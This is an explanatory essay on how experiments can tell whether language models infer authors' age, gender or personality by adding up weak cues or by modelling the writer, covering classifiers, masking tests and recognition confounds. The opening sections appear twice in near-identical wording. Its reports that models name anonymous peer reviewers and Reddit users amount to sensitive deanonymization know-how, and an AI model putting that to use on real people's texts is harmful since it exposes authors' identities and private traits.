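# How experiments can tell weak-cue aggregation from a model of the author's mind

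## Two explanations of how a model infers an author's traits

Author profiling means inferring facts about a writer, such as age, gender, native language or personality, from the writing alone. Police investigators and market researchers are interested in it, and for years they relied on small statistical programs, each trained to infer one trait. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do it zero-shot, meaning without labeled examples of the task. For example, a user can paste in a text and ask how old the author is.

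We don't know how models infer an author's traits. They might add up many small statistical hints, or they might estimate what the author is like and reason from that. The difference matters in practice because a model with such an estimate could also predict things about the author that the text never mentions.

An extra-credit question on a community-college biology final asked students what happiness is and whether they were happy. A 17-year-old student began with a definition, remarked that people understand the word differently, gave an example and ended with "I am unsure if I am happy." In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Lee showed this answer to six language models, along with answers by a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old, and asked which writer was which. With no information about where the texts came from, Claude Fable 5 matched the answer to the 17-year-old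 in 33 of 36 sessions and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42.

Suppose a model answers "17" when asked an author's age. It could do this by weak-cue aggregation, which means combining many barely informative features without representing the person who produced them. Perhaps teenagers are slightly more likely than middle-aged people to write "for example" after a definition and to discuss happiness without mentioning a job or children. The formal vocabulary weakly suggests an older author. Combining these cues could produce "17" without the model representing a student at any step.

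A person model would reach the age of 17 differently, by inferring that a student is answering a teacher for marks. Students write more stiffly in that situation than they talk, so the stiffness reflects the occasion much more than the writer's age. The writer also treats happiness as something to define and mentions nothing from an adult's life, which fits a 17-year-old. Both explanations can account equally easily for the wrong answer, "45", since cue aggregation could put more weight on formal vocabulary and a person model could mistakenly picture a reflective adult.

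### Cues, weights and the linear classifier

A cue is an observable feature of a text, such as an emoji, a function word or a topic, that correlates with a trait of its author. Cue validity is how strongly the cue correlates with the trait in a given population and genre. Cue utilization is how strongly a judge's answers depend on the cue, whether or not it is valid. For example, human readers rely heavily on first-person pronouns as a sign that a human rather than an AI wrote a text, although the cue is not valid. The terms go back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose lens model describes how a judge infers something hidden from imperfect signs. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies the lens model to language models as judges and points out that a judge can do badly because the text contains no valid cues or because the judge ignores or misuses the valid ones.

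The simplest machine that works on cues is a linear classifier. It multiplies each cue by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the value of cue i (for example, 1 if present and 0 if absent, or a word's frequency), wᵢ is its weight and b is a starting value. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, so a sum of zero means the two are equally likely. For the exam answer, where the choice is between 17 and 45, invented weights might be −0.5 for formal vocabulary, +0.4 for an example after a definition, +0.8 for no mention of work or children and +0.2 for an undecided ending. With b at zero, the total is 0.9, which gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of 17, or a probability of about 71%.

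The weights are the classifier's cue utilization. Training moves them toward values that predict the labels in the training texts, so they track each cue's validity in those texts, with some allowance for cues that overlap. The weights do not change from text to text, so formal vocabulary lowers the score by 0.5 in both an exam paper and a message to a friend.

### What a person model must do

A person model is an internal estimate of the author's traits, knowledge, aims and situation. It must both explain why this person wrote this text in this situation and predict what the same person would do elsewhere. For example, it should predict how the biology student would text his friends, or which later questions he would get wrong. The definition includes these two requirements because the statement "the model pictures the author" is too loose to test.

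*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) draws a similar distinction between two accounts of how people infer one another's mental states. On the model-based account, an observer has an intuitive theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and uses it to infer the mental state behind an action. On the cue-based account, the observer has only direct associations between actions and mental states, such as between reaching for an object and wanting it.

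The essay *Truesight* argues that language models ought to have person models because of how they are trained. Its title is a nickname for the ability to infer facts about authors from their texts. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the best predictor of what comes next is who is writing, since an economist and a schoolchild write differently. That is a good reason to expect sensitivity to authors. But it seems to me premature to infer a person model from this, because a large enough stock of associations between earlier and later words would also reduce prediction error.

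## Two explanations of how a model infers an author's traits

Author profiling is inferring facts about a writer, such as age, gender, native language or personality, from the writing alone. It interests police investigators and market researchers. Earlier profiling programs were small statistical models trained for one trait at a time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do it zero-shot, meaning without labeled examples of the task. For example, someone can paste in a text and ask how old the author is.

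How models infer an author's traits is an open question. They might add up many small statistical cues, or they might form an estimate of the author and reason from that. The difference matters in practice because a model with an estimate of the author could also predict things about that person that the text never mentions.

An extra-credit question on a community-college biology final asked students what happiness is and whether they were happy. One 17-year-old began his answer with a definition, remarked that people understand the word differently, gave an example and ended with "I am unsure if I am happy." In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Lee showed six language models this answer and two others, by a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old, and asked which writer was which. When given no information about where the texts came from, Claude Fable 5 matched the 17-year-old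 to his answer in 33 of 36 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 did so in 4 of 42.

Suppose a model guesses that an author is 17. It could reach this answer by weak-cue aggregation, which means combining many barely informative features without representing the person who produced them. Perhaps teenagers are slightly more likely than middle-aged people to follow a definition with "for example" and to discuss happiness without mentioning a job or children. The formal vocabulary is weak evidence of an older author. The model could combine these cues to get 17 without representing the author as a student.

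A person model would reach the same answer differently. It would represent the author as a student answering a teacher for marks. Students in that position write more stiffly than they talk, so the stiffness is evidence about the occasion and hardly any about age. The writer also treats happiness as a topic to define and mentions nothing from an adult's life, which fits a 17-year-old. Either process could just as easily produce the wrong answer, "45", if cue aggregation gave more weight to formal vocabulary or the person model mistakenly pictured a reflective adult.

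### Cues, weights and the linear classifier

A cue is an observable feature of a text, such as an emoji, a function word or a topic, that correlates with a trait of its author. Cue validity is how strongly the cue correlates with the trait in a given population and genre. Cue utilization is how strongly a judge's answers depend on the cue, whether or not it is valid. The distinction goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose lens model describes a judge inferring something hidden from imperfect signs. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applies the lens model to language models as judges, and points out that a judge can do badly because the text holds no valid cues or because the judge ignores or misuses the valid ones. Judges can also use a cue that isn't valid, as human readers do when they take first-person pronouns as a sign that a human rather than an AI wrote a text.

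The simplest machine that works on cues is a linear classifier. It multiplies each cue by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the value of cue i (for example, 1 if present and 0 if absent, or a word's frequency), wᵢ is its weight and b is a starting value. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, so a sum of zero means the two are equally likely. For the exam answer, with 17 and 45 as the options, some invented weights might be −0.5 for formal vocabulary, +0.4 for an example after a definition, +0.8 for no mention of work or children and +0.2 for an undecided ending. If b is zero, the total is 0.9, which makes the odds of "17" about 2.5 to 1 and its probability about 71%.

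The weights are the classifier's cue utilization. Training fits them to predict the labels in the training texts, so they roughly track each cue's validity in those texts, with some adjustment for overlapping cues. The weights are the same for every text, so formal vocabulary lowers the score by 0.5 whether it appears in an exam paper or a message to a friend.

### What a person model must do

"The model pictures the author" is too vague to test unless we define a person model by what it must do. We can define it as an internal estimate of the author's traits, knowledge, aims and situation that must both explain why this person wrote this text in this situation and predict what the same person would do elsewhere. For the biology student, it might predict how he texts his friends or which other exam questions he gets wrong.

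Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, made a similar distinction about how people infer one another's mental states. On the model-based account, an observer has an intuitive theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and uses it to work backward from an action to the mental state that caused it. On the cue-based account, the observer has only direct associations between actions and mental states, such as between reaching for an object and wanting it.

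The essay *Truesight*, named after a nickname for the ability to infer things about authors from their texts, argues that language models ought to have person models because of how they are trained. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the strongest predictor of what comes next is who is writing, since an economist and a schoolchild write differently. That is a good reason to expect sensitivity to authors, but a weaker reason to expect a person model, because a large enough set of associations between earlier and later words would also reduce prediction error. The essay concedes that most of the evidence so far is anecdotal.

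### Two further rivals

A linear classifier is a weak version of the cue-aggregation explanation, since a large neural network can surely learn more complex rules. A flexible cue combiner also learns interactions between cues, so that one cue can change how much another counts, but it still maps text features directly to labels. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, described rules of this kind for clinicians and called them configurational models. One version multiplies pairs of test scores together before weighting them.

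Suppose formal wording appears in 80% of what teenagers write for teachers and 10% of what they write to friends, while for adults the figures are 80% and 40%. Formal wording on an exam is then no evidence of age, but in a message to a friend it favors an adult author by four to one. A linear classifier must give formal wording the same weight in both settings. A flexible cue combiner can learn the interaction between wording and setting, weighting the cue differently in each, if its training data includes enough exams and messages. A person model could derive the same two weights from people's reasons for writing formally, and it could also handle a letter to a landlord without having seen any labeled ones. In familiar settings, the flexible cue combiner and the person model may be indistinguishable.

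Recognition is a different kind of rival explanation, in which the model identifies an author it knows from its training data and takes the traits from what it knows about that author. Someone who recognizes a paragraph of Hemingway needs no stylistic evidence that the writer was male. Current models recognize authors on a large scale. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews, though success depends heavily on how much of the author's writing the model has seen.

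### Why accuracy does not decide

Classifiers that count words were profiling authors with some success long before chatbots. In work from 2009, computer scientists represented each text by the frequencies of its function words, parts of speech and 1,000 content words, and a program learned a weight for each. On blogs by 19,320 people, the weighted sums sorted authors into three age bands (13–17, 23–27 and 33–47) with about 78% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for always guessing the most common band. The researchers left out the ages in between, which made the task easier. Style and content words predicted gender about equally well. Women used more pronouns, and men used more determiners and prepositions.

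Personality was harder to infer. The researchers took essays by 198 psychology students who had scored in the top or bottom third for neuroticism, roughly the tendency to worry. Style features told the two groups apart 65.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is not far below the 69% that close friends averaged in separate studies. Ten style features alone gave 63.6%, and nobody would say that a list of ten weights contains a model of an anxious student.

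Simple classifiers still pick up such signals. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) and decision trees on Reddit comments. These classifiers predicted gender, age and personality type better than always guessing the most common category. Their inputs were embeddings, lists of numbers that a small neural network computes from each comment, so that network may have done part of the inference.

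In a 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an older OpenAI model, read essays from 2012 dating profiles, about 300 words per person, and answered questions such as whether the author was male or female. It got gender right 86% of the time and also did well on education and ethnicity. It did no better on sexuality, or on whether the author was over 30, than a baseline that used only each group's share of the population. Because the profiles might have been in the training data, the experimenters also tested the model on student essays too recent to have been included. Its gender accuracy was still 80%.

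Recognition looks unlikely there, since the model can have had prior information about few of those students. The other explanations all remain possible. Comparing the 2024 scores with the 2009 ones isn't useful because the texts and their lengths differed, and even a fair comparison would show only which system extracts more information. The failures on age and sexuality don't rule out a model of the author either, because such a model can be inaccurate and people on dating sites sometimes misstate their age.

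### When an ideal reasoner also adds

Even good comparisons cannot always separate the two explanations, because under one condition a perfect reasoner about people would also add up cues.

Let T mean that the author is a teenager, A that the author is an adult, and x₁ to xₙ the cues in the text. Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading:

P(T | x) / P(A | x) = [P(T) / P(A)] × [P(x | T) / P(x | A)]

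The reasoner therefore needs to know how likely a teenager is to write this text, and how likely an adult is. Now suppose the cues are independent given the trait: among teenagers, those who use formal vocabulary are no more or less likely than others to end undecided, and likewise among adults. Then P(x | T) is just the product of the separate probabilities P(xᵢ | T). Taking logarithms turns products into sums, a step that *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) sets out in the same form:

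log-odds = log [P(T) / P(A)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | T) / P(xᵢ | A)]

This is naive Bayes, and it has the same form as the linear classifier. The prior odds go into b, and each cue contributes a fixed amount, its log-likelihood ratio. For cues that are either present or absent, wᵢ is the contribution of presence minus that of absence, and the contributions of absence are added to b. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) shows that every naive Bayes model with such cues corresponds to exactly one logistic regression that gives the same probability for every combination of cues.

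In the other direction, one logistic regression fits infinitely many naive Bayes models, which gives experimenters a difference to test. Khosravi and colleagues give a two-cue example in which two quite different sets of assumptions about how often each cue occurs lead to the same four answers: 70% with both cues present, 74% with only the first, 20% with only the second and 24% with neither. One set implies that 23% of cases show neither cue, and the other implies 6%. If the first cue is hidden while the second is present, Bayes' rule gives about 47% under one set and about 35% under the other. So two systems can agree on every complete text and still differ in the probabilities they assign to texts and in their answers when part of the evidence is missing.

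Real cues are seldom independent. An exam makes both formal vocabulary and a tidy example more likely, whatever the author's age. A reasoner who allows for this must average over possible situations s, so that P(x | T) = Σ P(s | T) × P(x | T, s), and the logarithm no longer splits into one term per cue. Testing with dependent cues can sometimes expose a linear classifier, but Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, proved that naive Bayes can pick the best label even when its cues depend strongly on one another, because its probability estimate only has to fall on the right side of the threshold. On 28 real data sets, it beat a standard decision-tree program 19 times and lost 9 times. The dependence does make its probabilities less accurate, so an experiment that records only the chosen label can miss a difference that the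 log-odds would reveal.

Fitting a formula to a judge's answers does not solve the problem, because different calculations can produce the same answers. Hoffman noted that x + y and √(x² + 2xy + y²) give identical predictions for positive scores. He used the term "paramorphic representation" for a formula that reproduces judgments without revealing the process behind them. In his example, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight test scores and explained at length how he weighed certain scores in pairs. A model built to his description correlated .88 with his ratings, and a plain weighted sum correlated .91. The correlations do not show whether he was wrong about his own process or the sum approximated a more complex one.

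Baker and colleagues had more success telling the two explanations apart because they asked about desires as well as beliefs. Their participants watched a figure walk around a building in search of a food truck, then judged what the figure had believed and what it wanted. A linear model of motion cues predicted the belief judgments about as well as a model of the figure's mind did (correlations of .77 and .78), but it predicted the desire judgments much less well (.62 against .91).

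Tests on language models likewise need conditions in which the explanations predict different answers:

- **Missing cues.** Once an experimenter strips out topic words, names or other strong cues, an answer that rested on them should collapse, while one that rested on other evidence about the author should hold up.
- **A single edit.** Changing one cue moves a linear classifier's log-odds by the same amount in every text, whereas a person model should respond according to why the cue is there.
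- **Misleading style.** When the situation accounts for the style, as with the 17-year-old's exam answer, adding up the usual cues gives the wrong age and a good person model can still give the right one.
- **Unfamiliar genres, topics and languages.** Weights learned on blogs lose their validity elsewhere, but an understanding of why people write as they do might carry over.
- **Shared mistakes.** A language model that works like a linear classifier should go wrong on the same individual texts, and with similar confidence.
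- **Several questions about one author.** If a single estimate of the author lies behind the answers, a change to that estimate should shift all of them in a coherent way.
- **Behavior outside the text.** A person model should help predict what the author would do in a situation the text never mentions, beyond what the trait label alone would allow.

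## Removing cues from the text

Ablation means taking something out of a text and asking the model the same question again. If a model says that a writer is 17, and says 45 once an experimenter has deleted the slang, then the answer depended on the slang. The full test has five steps:

1. Choose a class of cues, such as topic words, before seeing any results.
2. Mask every cue in that class, for example by putting an underscore in place of each word.
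3. Ask the language model the same question about the full texts and the masked ones.
4. Run a linear classifier, trained on labeled texts from the same population, on both versions.
5. Compare how much the model and the classifier lose.

The drop in the classifier's accuracy shows how much removing the cues hurts weak-cue aggregation. If the language model's accuracy drops about as much on the same texts, the result gives no reason to think that it models the author. If the language model stays accurate when the classifier doesn't, it must be using other evidence, which could be an estimate of the author or cues that the classifier was not given.

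The classifier can reasonably be run on masked texts with either its old weights or weights refitted to those texts. Keeping the old weights shows how much that classifier depended on the missing cues, and is the closer match to a language model that has not been trained on masked text. Refitting shows how much a weighted sum could still extract from the remaining text, so it is a better guide to how much evidence is left.

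In a removal test, experimenters mask one class of cues and leave everything else intact to find out whether the model needs that class. They can also run a retention test, masking everything except that class to find out how well the model performs with it alone.

### Why slow decay proves little

Suppose there are forty independent cues, and on each one teenagers and adults differ by 0.2 standard deviations. When a classifier adds up n of these cues, the gap between the two groups' average totals is 0.2n, while the spread within each group grows only as √n. The groups therefore end up 0.2√n standard deviations apart. If the groups are equally large, the cues follow normal distributions and the threshold sits halfway between the averages, then

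accuracy = Φ(0.1√n)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The middle column of the table gives the results. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for cues that overlap slightly, with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair within each group.

| Cues left | Accuracy, independent cues | Accuracy, overlapping cues |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 67% | 60% |
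| 10 | 62% | 59% |
| 4 | 58% | 57% |
| 1 | 54% | 54% |

Deleting half of the independent cues lowers the classifier's accuracy by only seven points, and deleting nine-tenths still leaves it above chance. When the cues overlap, accuracy falls so slowly that an ordinary experiment might miss the decline. Because this classifier uses nothing but cues, a similarly slow decline in a language model would not show that the model had formed a robust impression of the author.

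A sudden drop in accuracy is no more decisive than a gradual one. A single cue that separated the groups by 1.26 standard deviations would also give 74% accuracy, and masking it would reduce accuracy to 50%. We can infer from the speed of the decline whether the evidence was concentrated in a few cues or spread over many, but not how the model combined it.

The same arithmetic explains why removal and retention tests can seem to disagree. Masking four of the forty independent cues lowers accuracy only from 74% to 73%, which makes those four look worthless, but keeping only those four gives 58%, which makes them look useful. Both results are correct, because the other 36 cues largely make up for the missing four.

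### Keeping only function words and emotion words

*LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026) reports a retention test on personality. The texts were 226 introductions that graduate students had posted to a course forum (averaging 89 words), 2,468 essays in which people wrote whatever came to mind (averaging 672 words), and 164 Facebook statuses, one per user (averaging 17 words). Every writer had filled in a questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the models had to label each writer high or low on each trait.

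The five models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all small or old by the standards of late 2026. Harbison and Goel compared them on a sample of 226 essays, found similar patterns, and ran the full set on GPT-5.4-mini only.

The masking program kept punctuation, emoji and function words such as pronouns, prepositions and negations. It also kept words on published lists of emotion words and words about thinking. It replaced all other words with underscores, along with numbers, which might reveal an age, and then merged consecutive underscores into one. For example, "I'm living my life the way I want to" became "I'm _ my _ the _ I _ to".

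Harbison and Goel scored the answers in two ways. The first was a rank correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the model's labels have no association with the questionnaire's and 1 when they match perfectly. The second was Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the model and the questionnaire agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if the model assigned the same number of "high" labels at random. The correction matters for the introductions because 90% of those students scored high on openness. A model that labeled everyone high would be right 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

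These are the results for the full set of essays:

| Trait | ρ, full text | ρ, masked | κ, full text | κ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .168 | .158 | .124 | .145 |
| Conscientiousness | .220 | .121 | .220 | .119 |
| Extraversion | .187 | .147 | .187 | .144 |
| Agreeableness | .151 | .150 | .135 | .136 |
| Neuroticism | .115 | .083 | .044 | .026 |

Kappa fell most for conscientiousness. About half of the essay writers scored high on this trait, so its kappas before and after masking correspond to roughly 61% and 56% correct answers. In the forty-cue example, this is like going from eight independent cues to about two. With this many essays, the sampling error on each correlation is about .02, and only conscientiousness fell by clearly more than that noise. Kappa rose for openness after masking, which Harbison and Goel attribute to a change in how often the model answered "high"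 rather than to better information.

Agreeableness may have stayed stable because the model was adding up cues that the mask left in place, not because it had formed an impression of a kind person. The mask left about 70% of the words in the essays, and linear classifiers were already using cues like function words in 2009. Agreeableness may show up in pronouns and emotion words, in which case a weighted sum would survive the mask too. Harbison and Goel didn't run a linear classifier, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Adding one would be easy, since the essays are public and labeled.

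The introductions gave a clear signal only for extraversion. Before masking, seven of ten model-prompt combinations showed a statistically detectable association. After masking, only two did, and GPT-4o-mini's correlation fell from .226 to .062. The course had asked students to mention their hobbies, so masking would remove much of the information in a post about playing sports with friends.

The Facebook statuses had hardly any signal for masking to remove. Of 50 associations on the full statuses, four passed a 5% significance test, and chance alone would produce two or three. GPT-4o's correlation for neuroticism dropped from .184 to −.058, but the masked statuses kept only ten words on average, about two of them from the lists of emotion and thinking words.

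### Why not ask the model what it used?

Asking the model to explain its judgments would be a quicker way to find out which cues matter. Harbison and Goel tried this with GPT-4o-mini's judgments of extraversion in the 226 introductions. One of them classified every explanation as linguistic, as topical or demographic, or as a mixture. When they simply asked for reasons, 50.0% of the explanations were purely linguistic. When they told the model to judge only by writing style and word choice, 67.7% were purely linguistic, and 31.9% still mentioned topics or demographics.

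The explanations changed with the instructions, but accuracy did not change consistently across models. The types of explanation also differed little between right and wrong answers. Only one person coded the explanations, so the percentages are rough, and the boundary between the categories was unclear. For example, one explanation coded as linguistic was that the student wrote about academic interests and used no "social or outgoing language", which seems at least partly about topic.

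Desai and colleagues found a cue that a model cited but did not need. They asked models whether humans or AI systems had written various documents and who had supplied the ideas. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. The researchers then took 190 documents that mentioned a year, changed every year to 2026 and asked again. At most four of Opus 5.5's 190 verdicts changed on each question, about as many as in a rerun of the originals. A weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, changed 30 verdicts on who had supplied the ideas, compared with 11 in a rerun.

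The reruns are worth copying because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Without a rerun, an experimenter could mistake this variation for an effect of the mask.

### Deleting the evidence that a model picks out

In *PsyTEx*, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had each model choose which passages to remove. The model listed the signs by which it would recognize a trait in writing, then tagged the passages in a text that showed those signs. The researchers deleted the tagged passages and asked the model to judge the trait again from the remainder, which they called "trivial text". They reasoned that a model that really used its knowledge of personality should do worse on the remainder.

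Accuracy changed little on stream-of-consciousness essays from the same collection that Harbison and Goel used. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the Big Five traits, was 57% both before and after the deletions. Llama 3's fell from 55% to 54%, and OpenChat's fell from 55% to 51%. Two other models improved slightly. Bhandarkar and colleagues took this as evidence that language models struggle to interpret personality. They also found that varying details such as the prompt's wording changed 20–40% of the models' individual decisions.

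But accuracy that starts at 57% can fall only seven points before it reaches chance, and GPT-4o's answers changed much more than the average shows. For conscientiousness, GPT-4o correctly labeled 71% of the high scorers before the deletions and 15% after them. Among low scorers, its accuracy rose from 49% to 93%. Since about half of the writers were high scorers, GPT-4o must have called about 61% of all the writers conscientious before the deletions and about 11% after them. Random changes of answer would not all go in one direction like this. GPT-4o was clearly using the deleted passages, even though its overall accuracy on this trait fell only from 60% to 54%.

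A linear classifier would do the same thing. The tagged passages were evidence for a high score, so deleting them leaves mostly negative contributions, and the total drops below the threshold for nearly everyone. A person model could also do it, since a reader who sees no sign of diligence may reasonably suspect the writer isn't diligent. So the shift shows sensitivity to the deleted passages but does not favor either explanation.

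Experiments that remove cues should record the log-odds and check whether high scorers still tend to get higher values than low scorers, since a shift that affects everyone equally doesn't change that ordering. They should also fix the class of cues in advance, as Harbison and Goel did, because a test in which the model tags its own evidence has all the problems of self-explanation.

### Giving the model more and more of the evidence

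An experimenter can also start with very little and add evidence in stages, instead of masking words. Desai and colleagues did this to test author identification. They took 34 recent computational linguistics papers that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, had labeled human-written, and removed the bibliography and the authors' names, affiliations and email addresses. Opus 5.5 gave two names per paper, and an answer counted as correct if either was an author.

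| Evidence | Question | Papers with an author named |
|---|---|---|
| Five topic keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

The share of authors identified rises from 12% with the topic alone to 53% with the abstract. The abstract contains the authors' own sentences and a much more specific description of the topic, so either could explain the increase. The further gain from abstract to full text is harder to interpret because the question also changes, the full text adds citations as well as style, and the gain is only eight papers out of 34.

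A comparison on peer reviews is cleaner in one respect, because one condition uses only text written by people other than the reviewer. Opus 5.5 named 2.0% of the reviewers when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28.4% when it saw the review itself. Knowing who works on a topic evidently helps little in predicting whom an editor will ask. The 26-point difference must come from the review, either from how the reviewer writes or from what the reviewer chooses to say.

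Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. These figures come from different reviews, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of removing self-citations. Reviewers who cite themselves may be better known, and many of the reviews without self-citations were written by AI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from naming 12.5% of reviewers who didn't cite themselves to naming 24.6% when the researchers excluded reviews that Pangram had labeled as AI-written. A proper ablation would delete the self-citations from the 106 reviews that had them and run the model again.

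Desai and colleagues also tested paraphrase. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to make the author's style harder to identify and keep the meaning the same. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on private peer reviews, from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, from 20% to 16% on short stories, and from 35% to 31% on research papers.

Wording therefore seems to matter a great deal in reviews and hardly at all in papers, where the methods and citations survive a rewrite. But part of the drop may occur because the rewrites are AI prose, and a model may decline to name a human author for text that looks machine-written. In a separate run on public reviews, about half of Fable 5.2's replies that named nobody mentioned AI writing or AI assistance. Rewriting can also blur small details that seem unimportant, such as an unusual technical term.

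### Why recognition must be ruled out

Naming an author is a different task from inferring the author's traits. But if a model recognizes the author in an experiment on traits, the experiment shows nothing about how the model handles cues.

Desai and colleagues showed models an author's name or username with no text attached and had them rate their familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 later identified the writer of 76% of anonymous conference reviews by people it had rated 3, and of none by people it had rated 0.

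Measures of public exposure show the same pattern. Among authors of short stories, Fable 5.2 named 4% of those without a profile on the book site Goodreads, 50% of those with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all of those with more than 10,000. On Reddit, it named 2% of users who had been inactive in that forum over the previous year and 69% of those with more than 500 posts and comments.

A gradient like this was bound to appear, because no reader can name a complete stranger. It doesn't show that models infer traits by recognizing people. But recognition could account for much of a model's high accuracy on the traits of novelists, academics or active Reddit users, which makes that accuracy hard to interpret.

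Recognition is an especially awkward confound for ablation because it can persist after the stylistic cues are removed. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of the 34 stories by writers it was very familiar with, and it still attributed 27.5 correctly on average after paraphrase. A model that recognizes a novelist from the plot can report the novelist's gender even if the prose has been completely rewritten. An experimenter who overlooked recognition would see the answer survive the loss of every stylistic cue and might attribute it to a person model.

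Some evidence suggests that a model's knowledge of a familiar author goes beyond matching texts to names. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then had it guess who had written each comment. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew and had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor had identified.

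So the knowledge works in both directions, from text to author and from author to text, as it would if it came from a model of the person. But a list of the user's favorite topics and phrases might be enough for that, and the same model wrote the imitations and judged them. Even if Opus 5.5 has rich models of people it has read for years, we still wouldn't know what it does with a stranger's essay.

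### Controls for recognition

Experimenters can use texts that have never been public so that a model can't have memorized them, but it can still recognize their authors, as Fable 5.2 did with the private conference reviews. Texts that appeared after the model's release have the same weakness.

Removing obvious identifiers also helps. Desai and colleagues removed bylines, biographies, links to personal pages, and comments that contained the user's own username. They kept indirect clues such as self-citations, which was reasonable for their purpose, but a test of trait inference should exclude those clues too.

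Unknown authors are a stronger control. Harbison and Goel's student introductions come close to this, since the texts were private, the researchers had removed names, and most graduate students have little public writing. But unknown authors are probably younger than known ones and less likely to write for a living, so cues that are valid for them may not be valid for other authors. Experimenters also need to check that the authors are unknown to the model.

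When a data set mixes known and unknown authors, the experimenter can sort them by familiarity and calculate accuracy on the trait at each level. If a model judges gender equally well for strangers and for famous writers, recognition can't be contributing much. The model's own familiarity ratings are a good basis for the sorting. When a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified was compared with one that it didn't, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time. Sorting by posting activity, the obvious alternative, would have ranked the identified account higher 78% of the time.

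The experimenter can also ask the model to name the author and set aside every text where it succeeds. One attempt isn't enough, because over five runs on 1,240 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the author correctly every time for 25% of the comments and only some of the time for another 12%. Accuracy also depends on reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks before answering. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy was 8% at the lowest setting and 38% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, it was close to 90% at every setting. A low-effort check therefore misses authors the model could name with more thought, so the check should use at least as much effort as the question about traits.

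Even a careful check can't rule out partial recognition. A model might fail to name a commenter but still connect the comment with a small circle of economists whose posts it has read, nearly all of them men. This is one reason to prefer authors with no public writing over authors the model failed to name.

### When the mask breaks the test

Even with unknown authors, a mask can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the cues it removes. Language models are trained on very few essays in which a third of the words are underscores, and Harbison and Goel acknowledge that their masked texts may not resemble anything in the training data. A model may do badly on such a text because the relevant cues are gone, or just because it has trouble processing text with so many gaps.

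Masked texts are also shorter, and models do worse on short texts. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000 words. Some of that difference may come from better-known authors publishing longer pieces, but a shorter text also gives a model less evidence of every kind.

Masking the same number of words at random controls for both problems. If it lowers accuracy as much as masking topic words does, the drop isn't specific to the topic words. The random words should match the target words in type, because deleting "the" makes a sentence look odd without removing much information. Experimenters can also ask the model an easy question whose answer is still in the masked text. If the model gets it wrong, it isn't processing the text properly, so its guesses about the author are weak evidence.

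Redundancy causes the opposite error. If a teenager's text mentions both homework and a math teacher, masking either one alone changes almost nothing, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Masking larger classes of cues reduces this problem but makes the text less like normal writing.

The most serious difficulty is that masking may remove information a person model needs. Masking the topic words in the 17-year-old's answer about happiness may hide the fact that the text is an exam answer. A good reader could then mistake its stiffness for a sign of age. A person model's accuracy can therefore collapse under masking just as a classifier's does, so a collapse is not evidence against a person model.

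Because of this weakness, a better test is to mask two classes of cues separately and together. In the earlier example, formal wording was no evidence of age on an exam but favored an adult in a message to a friend. When a good reader can see that the text is an exam, masking the formal wording should not change the answer. If the setting is masked and exams and messages are equally likely, the earlier percentages average out to formal wording in 45% of teenagers' texts and 60% of adults', so it favors an adult by 4 to 3. Masking the formal wording as well should then raise the log-odds of "teenager" by about 0.29.

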